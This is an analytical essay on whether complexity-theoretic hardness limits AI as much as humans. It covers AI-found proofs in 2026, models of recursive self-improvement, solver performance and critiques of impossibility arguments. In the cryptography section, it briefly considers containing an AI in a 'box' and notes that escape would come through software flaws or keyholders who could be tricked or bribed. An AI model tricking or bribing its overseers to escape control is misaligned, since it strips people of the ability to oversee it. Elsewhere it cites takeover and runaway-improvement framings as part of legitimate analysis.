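Fortnow wrote in June 2026 that people and machines, separately or together, would not settle P versus NP in his lifetime. One of his reasons was that he couldn't get an AI to produce a full Lean-checked proof of even a trivial fact about P. Less than six months later, Anthropic published a Lean-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, which he called the most important complexity result of the year so far. He kept his forecast because he thought the proof offered no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation. In December he compared using language models on P versus NP to getting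 many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon.

On 24 November, Aaronson wrote that the refutation of ETH had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP had raised it to 96%. The next day, after the lower bound for matrix multiplication, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. He had never expected proving a lower bound with any exponent above 2 for matrix multiplication to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

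The two forecasts agree on the answer but differ on when it will be proved. Fortnow's point about missing techniques is serious, since the new lower bounds all apply to restricted models. But matrix multiplication had also lacked a promising approach, and the proof still came within weeks of the upper bound.

Paturi, Impagliazzo and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising a review of the ETH refutations. Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated, but Impagliazzo would have preferred a human to find the refutation and explain the thinking behind it.

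### Codes without a guarantee

Nobody has proved a lower bound on factoring that would make RSA safe, so a polynomial-time algorithm for ordinary computers might exist. A proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't rule one out, because factoring isn't known to be NP-complete. If P = NP, however, factoring is in P.

The security of other cryptographic schemes is also only conjectured. HAWK is a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from people, found an unexploited symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. The resulting attack still takes exponential time, but users would need keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of the scheme's appeal.

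There are also rumors of larger, unpublished results. Based on several sources, Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies hold one or more major findings about cryptography. He is much less sure what they are, and warns that the details may have been garbled in retelling. Until the findings are published, they are not evidence about any particular code.

### The state of the third premise

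The third premise supports the argument about machines only if it gives an exponential, or nearly exponential, lower bound on problems that people want to solve. No such bound has been proved for the NP-complete problems. The version of the premise with a fixed δ is false for 3-SAT, although the algorithms that refute it are useless at any size that could occur. Weaker versions, including the Satisfiability Hypothesis and P ≠ NP, may well be true. The proved bound for matrix multiplication is a modest polynomial, and machines already multiply matrices with many thousands of rows.

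AI systems found both the new methods and the proofs that better ones don't exist. Both kinds of result apply to people as well as machines. Anyone with enough time or a computer can use a published algorithm. By OpenAI's bound, any general formula for multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices exactly needs at least 15,812 multiplications or divisions, whether a person or a computer does the calculation.

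## Whether hardness puts people and machines on a level

These limits apply to both people and machines, but it doesn't follow that the two must end up at about the same level. Writers have reasoned that it does to reassure people about their jobs, to argue that no AI could become godlike, and to predict that self-improving AI will stall.

In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, asks why computers didn't put mathematicians out of work. In the 1960s NASA still employed people to do calculations by hand. Machines have since become a billion times more capable, yet the agency's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists now far outnumber the people who did those calculations. Myhrvold argues that every gain in computing power brings new problems within reach, but only with human help. Some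 problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so he thinks people who can extend what computers can solve won't run out of work, at least for now.

But the theorems he relies on give people no advantage. If a problem takes every computer too many operations, it takes a person too many as well. Mathematicians contribute better methods, but in 2026 AI models found some too, including methods for multiplying matrices. Gwern adds that Myhrvold's own examples weaken his argument. Myhrvold says machines play chess and Go at superhuman levels, and both games are computationally hard when the board can be any size.

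Keith Adams, who was involved in starting Facebook's AI research lab, wrote for the investment firm Pebblebed in April 2026 that fears of superintelligence rest on the word "intelligence", which has no technical definition. He would rather people reasoned from hardness, which does have one. Planning a route through many cities, satisfying a logical formula and packing a bag with the most valuable items are all NP-complete, so he expects such problems to limit any AI, as they limit people. He also suggests deliberately using hard problems to obstruct AI, as cryptographers use them to keep out eavesdroppers.

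Adams is right that intelligence doesn't exempt a machine from a theorem. But the theorems leave open how much can be done within the limits they set, and whether people are anywhere near those limits.

### Naam's model of self-improvement

The most quantitative version of the argument is about AI that designs better AI. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argues that this process won't produce runaway growth in intelligence, because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, and they still can't model most molecules exactly. Even their fastest approximate methods take time that grows as the square of the molecule's size. If the difficulty of designing a mind also grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built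 it could design one 40% more intelligent than itself. The next step would add 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking, so no later AI would be more than twice as intelligent as the first.

These figures follow if the work needed to design a mind is the square of its ability. A team of ability 1 that spends a few years building an AI of ability 2 does 2^2 = 4 units of work. The AI is twice as productive, so in the same time it does 8 units, enough to design a mind of ability √8 = 2.83. That mind does 4 × 2.83 = 11.3 units, enough for one of ability √11.3 = 3.36. The gains shrink every round, and ability levels off at 4, where a mind does 16 units of work in the same time, just enough to design another mind of ability 4.

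The first column of figures in the table follows this rule. The other two change one assumption each.

| Round | Same resources, each mind designed from scratch | Same resources, each mind builds on the last design | From scratch, computing power doubles every round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 3.46 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 5.08 | 8 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 6.80 | 16 |
| 4 | 3.83 | 8.57 | 32 |
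| Eventually | 4 | No limit | No limit |

In the second version, a mind keeps its existing design and does only the additional work needed to improve it, so going from ability 2 to ability M takes M^2 − 4 units of work. Each round then adds nearly 2 to its ability, which grows without limit but doesn't explode. In the third version, steadily growing hardware turns the series of shrinking gains into a steady doubling.

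The ceiling therefore comes at least as much from fixing the resources and starting afresh each time as from the N^2. Gwern objects to both assumptions. In an earlier version of the essay, the AI designed a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, and he replied that it could copy itself and get 100%. He also argues that a capable AI would obtain more computers. A follow-up post that he quotes acknowledges that its calculations leave out new hardware arriving over time.

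Naam's argument would be stronger if difficulty rose more steeply with ability. If a mind of ability N took 2^N units of work to build, doubling the computing power every round would eventually add only a little over one unit of ability each time. He thinks exponential difficulty is quite possible, but nobody has measured how difficulty actually grows. *the ai explosion might never happen* describes the same uncertainty about software that improves itself on fixed hardware. Each doubling comes faster than the last if returns to research are above a certain threshold, but otherwise the process peters out.

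Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, points out that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually passes any number, but it grows slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10.

Naam also gives the real example of Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. Each doubling took roughly the same time. This is good evidence against an overnight takeoff but poor evidence for a plateau, because a constant doubling time is exponential growth.

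Even if the series stops, the comparison with people depends on where it stops. Gwern's analogy is a runaway train, which would be out of its driver's control long before it reached the speed of light. By the rule above, the N^2 series ends with a machine four times as able as the whole team that built the first one.

Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, agrees that there would be no overnight takeoff. If an AI tested 1,000 ideas for improving itself, one after another at 12 hours each, a single round would take 1.4 years. But if hardware kept improving a hundredfold every decade, an AI that started out needing 10,000 computers would need only one after twenty years. Its owners could then run 10,000 copies of it, or run one up to 10,000 times faster, even if the AI had not become any better at designing minds.

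### Large instances that solvers can handle

Nobody knows how to measure the task of designing minds. We have direct evidence about the fourth premise, that the problems that matter are hard, from problems that computer scientists understand better. Complexity theorists usually prove that finding an exact answer is hard in the worst case, but people often need neither an exact answer nor a method that handles the worst case.

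The largest tour problem that Gwern lists as solved exactly has 85,900 "cities", which were points on a computer chip. The proof, completed in 2006, took about 136 years of processor time. By 2007, researchers had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest. That tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, so a perfect one could save at most about 3,600 kilometres. A traveller would hardly notice the difference, but a haulier with thin profit margins does care about the last one or two per cent.

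Solvers for satisfiability handle even larger instances. In work that Gwern quotes, Jussi Rintanen translated problems from planning competitions into logical formulas. A satellite-scheduling problem became a formula with 19.89 million variables and 70 million clauses. The number of possible assignments has about six million digits, so they can't all be checked one by one. Rintanen's planner found a solution without undoing a single guess. For an airport problem with 1.12 million variables, it also proved that no plan of 65 steps exists, which meant ruling out every assignment at once.

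This is possible because formulas that describe real airports and satellites are highly structured, with one choice forcing many others, much as in 2-SAT. Engineers now routinely use such solvers in computer security and to check programs.

Some hard problems, such as the bag-packing problem on Adams's list, are also easy at the sizes people meet. A program can fill in a table with a row for each item and a column for each possible total weight, recording the greatest value that fits. For 100 items and a 20-kilogram limit, measured in grams, the table has two million entries, which a laptop can fill in almost at once. The problem is NP-hard because somebody could specify the weights to a hundred digits. The table would then need about 10^100 columns, but nobody packing a bag measures weights that precisely.

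When neither structure nor size helps, people can change the problem. Gwern cites warehouse robots that are worse than people at finding their way around. The owners paint lines or stick barcodes on the floor, so the robots no longer need to navigate well.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Naam gave protein folding as an example of a problem that had stayed hard for decades despite ever more computing power. In 1998 two groups of researchers proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in a simplified model, where the chain has only two kinds of bead and sits on a grid.

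In 2020 Google DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's error was nearly three times as large. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Determining the shape of a single protein in a laboratory can take months or years.

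AlphaFold can predict the shapes of most natural proteins, which are the ones biologists wanted, without solving the NP-hard problem. It learned from roughly 170,000 known structures, and it compares each new protein with related ones from other species, whose differences contain clues about which parts touch. It does worse on proteins with few known relatives. Natural proteins are probably also easier than the worst cases, since evolution favoured chains that fold reliably.

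### Small instances that defeat solvers

Despite these successes, hardness still limits machines. Suppose a company has to assign 30 departments to 30 sites so that the ones exchanging the most goods are close together. One famous instance of this size was not solved until 2000, when hundreds of computers worked on it for a week. Random formulas with about 4.26 clauses per variable are also hard. Solvers trying to prove that such a formula has no solution tend to reach their limit somewhere below a thousand variables, because the formula has little structure they can use.

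Anyone who can count sees that 16 pigeons cannot fit into 15 holes without two sharing. Written as a formula, the claim that they can has only 240 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon and a hole. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning most solvers use, which derives new clauses from old ones, needs exponentially many steps to refute this kind of claim as the number of pigeons grows. People beat a standard machine method here because they can count, but programmers have built counting into other solvers, which solve the problem easily.

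Cryptographers create hard instances on purpose. A modern cipher can use a 256-bit key chosen at random, so the key has no pattern to learn. A machine running on the Sun's entire output at Landauer's limit, erasing one bit per key, would need about 3 × 10^22 years to try every key. If no shortcut exists, this is the situation Adams describes, and neither a person nor a superintelligence would find the key by guessing.

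Attackers seldom have to guess, though. Gwern cites Edward Snowden's leaks, which revealed that the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapped private cables between data centres, stole keys and exploited software faults. The mathematics of the cipher was often among the least important factors in a system's security. So a box that used hard problems to contain an AI would also need sound software and hardware, and keyholders who couldn't be tricked or bribed. A more capable attacker does have an advantage on those points.

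### How people handle hard problems

In 1996 the psychologists James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod tested people on the tour problem. They gave volunteers maps of 10 and 20 points and asked them to draw the shortest round trip. The volunteers' tours came close to the best known ones, and were about ten times closer than those from three well-known simple heuristics. On average they were shorter than more than 99.9% of random tours. That figure slightly overstates the volunteers' skill, because 10 points allow 181,440 different round trips, and about 180 of those are in the top 0.1%.

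In 2006, Matthew Dry, Michael Lee and colleagues tested people on larger maps, with 10 to 120 points. The time people took grew roughly in proportion to the number of points, so they can't have been searching through the possible tours. Although nobody practises this task, their tours were typically only a few per cent longer than the shortest possible on the small maps, and very roughly a tenth longer on the largest.

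The volunteers also relied on eyesight. People seem to take in the overall outline of the map first and then fit in the points inside it. Given a table of distances instead, the volunteers would have lost most of their advantage. A computer doesn't need to see the map. If the formula that Hoos and Stützle fitted to the running times of the solver Concorde also holds for small maps, its median time for 120 points is about two seconds, including the proof that no shorter tour exists.

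MacGregor and Ormerod found that a map's difficulty depended more on the number of points inside the outline than on the total number of points. Mathematicians have since found an algorithm whose running time also depends more on the points inside. For n points, of which k are inside the outline, it takes about 2^k × k^2 × n operations. With 20 points, that is 5,120 operations if 4 are inside and 336 million if 16 are.

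The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij has built a general theory on this idea. Her tractable cognition thesis, published in 2008, is that the mind can only do computations that are feasible with the time and resources people have. If a psychologist proposes that people always find the best explanation for what they see, and finding it is NP-hard, the theory must be wrong as it stands. People must be solving something easier, perhaps a version in which computing time grows exponentially only with a quantity that stays small in daily life, like k on the maps.

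The thesis is meant to constrain psychologists' theories, but it also applies to machines. If everything people can do is tractable, hardness can't stop a machine from doing it. The machine may lack the right program, and that program may be difficult to find, but running it wouldn't take an impossible number of steps.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

All this assumes that brains compute. If they do, the theorems about computation apply to them just as they apply to chips. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

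They start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any set of axioms and rules, F, that a program could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers, G, that is true exactly when F can't prove it. If F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove G, so G is true. If a mathematician's reasoning were equivalent to F, the mathematician could still follow Gödel's argument and see that G is true, which F can't prove. They conclude that the mathematician's reasoning isn't equivalent to F and, since F could be any such system, that no machine can match the mathematician.

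The usual reply is that the mathematician has seen only that G is true if F is consistent, which F can also prove. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, and if F described everything a human brain might come to believe, it would be far too complicated for anyone to know that. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that a person might well be a machine but be unable to work out which one.

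Another reply is that people make mistakes and contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem puts no such limit on a machine that is allowed to do the same. Alan Turing made this point in the 1940s. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so the argument should apply to what they would accept after careful reflection. But a program can revise its conclusions too, and nobody has shown that careful reflection always produces consistent beliefs.

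Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose doesn't necessarily deny that thought is some kind of computation, only that a Turing machine could carry it out. Computing what a Turing machine can't would take physics nobody has discovered, since even quantum computers can't solve problems that are uncomputable for ordinary ones. If Penrose were right, it still would not follow that people are good at hard problems such as finding the shortest tour of 120 points.

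### The van Rooij theorem

A more recent argument is about whether anyone could build a machine like the brain. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues presented a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has ideal conditions, including unlimited access to examples of what people do in different situations. In the formal version, as set out in Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Ingenia can draw as many pairs of a situation and a behaviour as she likes from a distribution D. She must find a program, no longer than a given length, that chooses a suitable behaviour more often than chance. The margin can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

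The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example in that problem pairs a string of bits with a single bit, the label. Either some short program always predicts the label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to decide which is true. One could do this by running the fast learning method on the examples and testing the program it returned on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this kind of problem is NP-hard, so no fast learning method exists unless computers can solve every problem in NP quickly with the help of random choices.

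Guerzhoy objects that D changes meaning halfway through. At first it stands for human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance could be anything. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is among the things no method can learn.

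He tests this by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step of the proof still holds, so it would follow that no program can feasibly learn to label those photographs, yet programs have been learning to do so since 2012. The same proof would even make it intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey. He compares the mistake to declaring a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, without checking whether it is a 2-SAT formula.

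Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and photographs show objects with edges. A learning method can exploit this structure if its built-in assumptions fit it, as they did in the networks that first did well on ImageNet. According to Guerzhoy, repairing the proof would require defining human behaviour mathematically and showing that it remains hard to learn despite its structure.

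Van Rooij's side stresses that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample quickly, not every conceivable one. Guerzhoy replies that these distributions still include behaviour that nobody has shown people produce, such as the output of a cryptographic scrambling function. A person could compute such a function with pencil and paper, but the examples could then include the written working, which might make them much easier to learn from.

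A 2024 summary of the theorem in Neerlandistiek includes the proviso "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The theorem is hard to dispute with that proviso, but it no longer supports strong conclusions about actual AI, which relies on many additional assumptions. Van Rooij nevertheless concludes, in an abstract on the website of the Society for Mathematical Psychology, that any AI systems created in the short run are "at best decoys" of human thinking.

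The formal version also counts against that reading because it only requires Ingenia to beat chance by a modest margin. Language models learn from examples of what people wrote next in a given context, and they predict it far better than chance. One model's success can't refute a theorem about growth with n, but it is surprising if the task is supposed to be infeasible even approximately.

Guerzhoy reports that his objection has appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. He has also added an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system that produced people, so if producing beings with human language were intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This argument seems too quick, because evolution had billions of years and didn't learn from recordings of human behaviour, so its success doesn't contradict a theorem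 about learning from such recordings. Humanity is also a single case, and the theorem's sense of hardness doesn't apply to single cases. Evolution does show that no law of nature forbids building a mind like ours.

### Better heuristics are enough

Neither people nor machines have a fast method that always solves NP-complete problems, and probably neither ever will. Both rely on heuristics, and no theorem shows that their heuristics are equally good. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Scott Aaronson points out that P ≠ NP would limit all ordinary digital computers and plausibly brains as well, so it can't be what separates the two. To defeat humanity, he writes, machines would merely need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people inherited from a billion years of evolution, not a way to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. Machines have had better heuristics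 for finding short routes that visit every city on a map since 1973, when Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan published a method that typically gets within about 2% of the shortest route, even with thousands of cities.

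## Long-open mathematical problems as a test of capability

Finding a proof is another computationally hard problem that people and machines can attack only with heuristics. Famous open problems let us compare the two, because people have already spent decades on them. In 2026 AI systems solved many, and *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls them superhuman at this work. Whether that is right depends on whether they found proofs that people could not have found, or only found proofs sooner than people would have.

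### Why proofs are hard to find

A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact language. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the proof by going through the list once.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every text would mean trying about 100^n texts, if the alphabet has 100 symbols. This decision problem is in NP, because a proof is quick to check. It is also NP-complete, because satisfiability can be translated into it. Any logical formula can be turned into the statement "some choice of true and false makes this formula true". If that statement is true, it has a short proof, which consists of a choice that works and the evaluation of the formula, and if it is false, a sound set of axioms can't prove it. A fast method for finding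 short proofs would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann in a 1956 letter how many steps a machine would need to decide whether a statement has a proof of length n. This was fifteen years before anyone defined NP-completeness. He noted that if the number of steps grew only as n or n^2, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. Without a limit on the length of the proof, no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists.

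A single statement such as the Riemann hypothesis, like a single map of cities, is neither hard nor easy in this sense. We can't infer how much computation a proof requires from how long the problem has been open. Mathematicians look for proofs by solving simpler cases first and by borrowing techniques from related problems, and the AI systems of 2026 did much the same.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For each bit of fluid, they amount to

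external force = acceleration + pressure gradient − friction.

In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow always have solutions in a generalised sense, but he did not prove that these solutions stay smooth. The open question was whether a smoothly moving fluid could speed up without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

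The prize rules accept a blowup caused by an external force, provided the force is smooth. Without that condition the problem would be trivial, because anyone could write down a motion that reaches infinite speed and use the equation to calculate the force it needs. With a smooth force, the other terms in the equation have to grow without limit and still cancel almost exactly.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that this can happen. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the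 proof in Lean and check it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars.

OpenAI's staff gave the agents some direction, first setting them to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and passed the most useful ideas from each group of agents to the others.

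A blowup without external force is a stronger result, because the fluid's own motion must cause it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved that such a blowup occurs. They used AI heavily and produced a proof in Lean. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes their strategy as one experts had expected might work. A computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales, and a proof then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.

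### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...

and extends to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

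The position of the zeros determines how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below 10^12, and the standard estimating formula overstates this count by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the error here is at most about 1.1 million, and that this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number below which the primes are counted.

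Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). His announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, traces the argument back to Sergei Stepanov's simple proof of a version of the hypothesis for polynomials. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero several times over at every point being counted. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so if it is zero ten times over at each point, there are at most 100 points.

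Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero ten times over, because finding repeated zeros requires differentiation, and a whole number can't be differentiated. Alpöge had ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he identified the full problem that resembled it. Those ideas led him and Claude to replace the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that carry a highly symmetrical function from one setting to another. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million needs a thousand links. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

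The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. A person reading one line every ten seconds without a break would need more than five years to finish it. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads. Another, written independently, took under 28 minutes on 80 threads. The proof also covers the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and are used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

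A checker can only confirm that the code proves what it states, so people also had to make sure it stated the Riemann Hypothesis correctly. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, explains how they did this. Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Two of the programs that then checked the reasoning have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

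Machines had tried to prove the hypothesis before. In August Anthropic reported that an earlier Claude had failed to prove it but had found a new partial result. In October OpenAI's model proved that a strip of fixed width contains no zeros, whereas earlier proofs had covered only a region that kept narrowing. The proof of the hypothesis came three months after Claude's failure, and the model had changed in between. This suggests that a better method mattered, although Alpöge's guidance and the extra work may have mattered too.

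### A hundred years of agent time

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to match that. A group of that size probably put in fewer hours, because OpenAI moved many agents to the problem partway through.

Nobody has counted how long people spent on Navier–Stokes. The question was open for about 90 years, so an average of five mathematicians working on it full time would have put in 450 working years. The real number could easily be several times higher or lower. On this rough estimate, the agents put in about as many hours as people had, but in less than four days.

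An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, though, because agents produce words much faster. The agents wrote 130 billion tokens in at most 880,000 hours, so each averaged at least 41 tokens a second, or roughly 110,000 words an hour. A person talking at 150 words a minute says 9,000 words an hour, and would need more than 5,000 working years to say everything the agents wrote. But mathematicians do much of their thinking without words, and the 10,000 agents probably repeated a lot of one another's work. The human hours also produced the theory that the agents started from. This calculation can therefore show that the machines didn't need an astronomical amount of work, but not whether they thought better than people or only faster.

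A large computing budget is useful only if a system already has a good idea of where to look, so OpenAI's budget alone does not explain the result. If the agents had been trying every possible text in an alphabet of 100 symbols, 10,000 of them could have covered proofs only two symbols longer than one agent could in the same time, because each added symbol multiplies the number of possible texts by 100.

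Other results cost much less. In August OpenAI solved ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company put the token cost of all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reads that figure as the cost of each solution, and notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Even at $2,000 each, the solutions cost less than a mathematician's monthly salary.

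### Successes and attempts

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and disclosed how many problems its model had tried. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt, and used an average of three hours of computing for each solution it found. It therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. According to OpenAI's breakdown, cited in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried.

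The model failed on nine problems out of ten, but people would do far worse under the same conditions. A mathematician would need six working years to spend three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, and few colleagues would expect even one solution. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost is about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress.

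OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and repaired 14 others. Sources differ on how many problems came with complete Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues give 42%, or about 156, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127. The newspaper adds that OpenAI released no data on which problems the model failed to solve. Without that data, outsiders cannot tell whether the model mainly solved the easier problems on its list.

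A company that chooses its own problems can make its machines look better than they are. In September, for instance, OpenAI tried all six Millennium problems then open and announced a solution to one. It had taken agents off the other five, so those problems got less effort.

djbinder's list of open problems, ranked by how often papers mention them, gives a fairer measure because no AI company drew it up. djbinder found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four.

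Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a smaller share of the AI results (a fifth) than of the human results of the past decade (a quarter), even though machines might have an advantage on false conjectures. A fast computer can test many candidates, and one counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture. In OpenAI's October release, counterexamples made up 21% of the results.

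Any list of open problems also has a subtler bias, because it contains only problems that people have failed to solve. A machine that was no better than people overall, but had different strengths, could still do well on such a list. That might explain a few successes. It is a less convincing explanation for solving a third of the best-known problems in six months, many of them with the kinds of argument mathematicians use.

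The Riemann hypothesis is especially hard to dismiss as a lucky choice of test problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, points out that for decades people had named it as the mathematical result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. He adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

The raw number of problems solved is much weaker evidence. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, volunteers lent their AI subscriptions to a website called Left to Solve, which soon reported 2,616 solutions. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences and were never famous. Some proofs were valid but answered a question that someone had mistranslated into Lean.

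### Ideas that came from people

The Navier–Stokes proof builds heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa began developing a method for constructing blowups from an infinite series of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution, but together they form one that blows up. By 2023 the pair had applied the method to a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was not smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on this work and that the remaining step was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the prize problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

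OpenAI also had a hint, because it began after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It later realised that the rumours came from Alpöge and Buckmaster's work on related equations. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster questioned whether the company had learned from that work which direction to take. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the work before publication, and that the two approaches differ significantly. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even a false rumour can help, because people and machines search harder when told that a solution exists.

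But human mathematicians also build on earlier ideas, and much of their skill is seeing where an old idea might work. After the October release, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected comments from mathematicians. One of them, Roman Sauer, had a favourite trick that replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be more different, and he called both solutions deeply creative. The trick was already in print, but no person had applied it to either problem.

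With more time, people would probably have found one of the two famous proofs themselves, but this is less clear for the other. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were one step from a forced blowup, so people would probably have found one within some years. For that result, the machines' advantage looks mainly like speed. Nobody is known to have been so close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo's 940-page manuscript is an attempt at a different proof, but he says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. People might still have succeeded with another century, but they had already had 160 years, so the machine's lead was at least large enough that the best mathematicians alive might never have caught up.

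Alpöge's role complicates this verdict, because he chose the approach and the earlier Claude had failed without him. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a specialist and a model could do together than of what the model could do alone. It is also evidence that the model was the stronger of the two by the end, since Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all the arguments.

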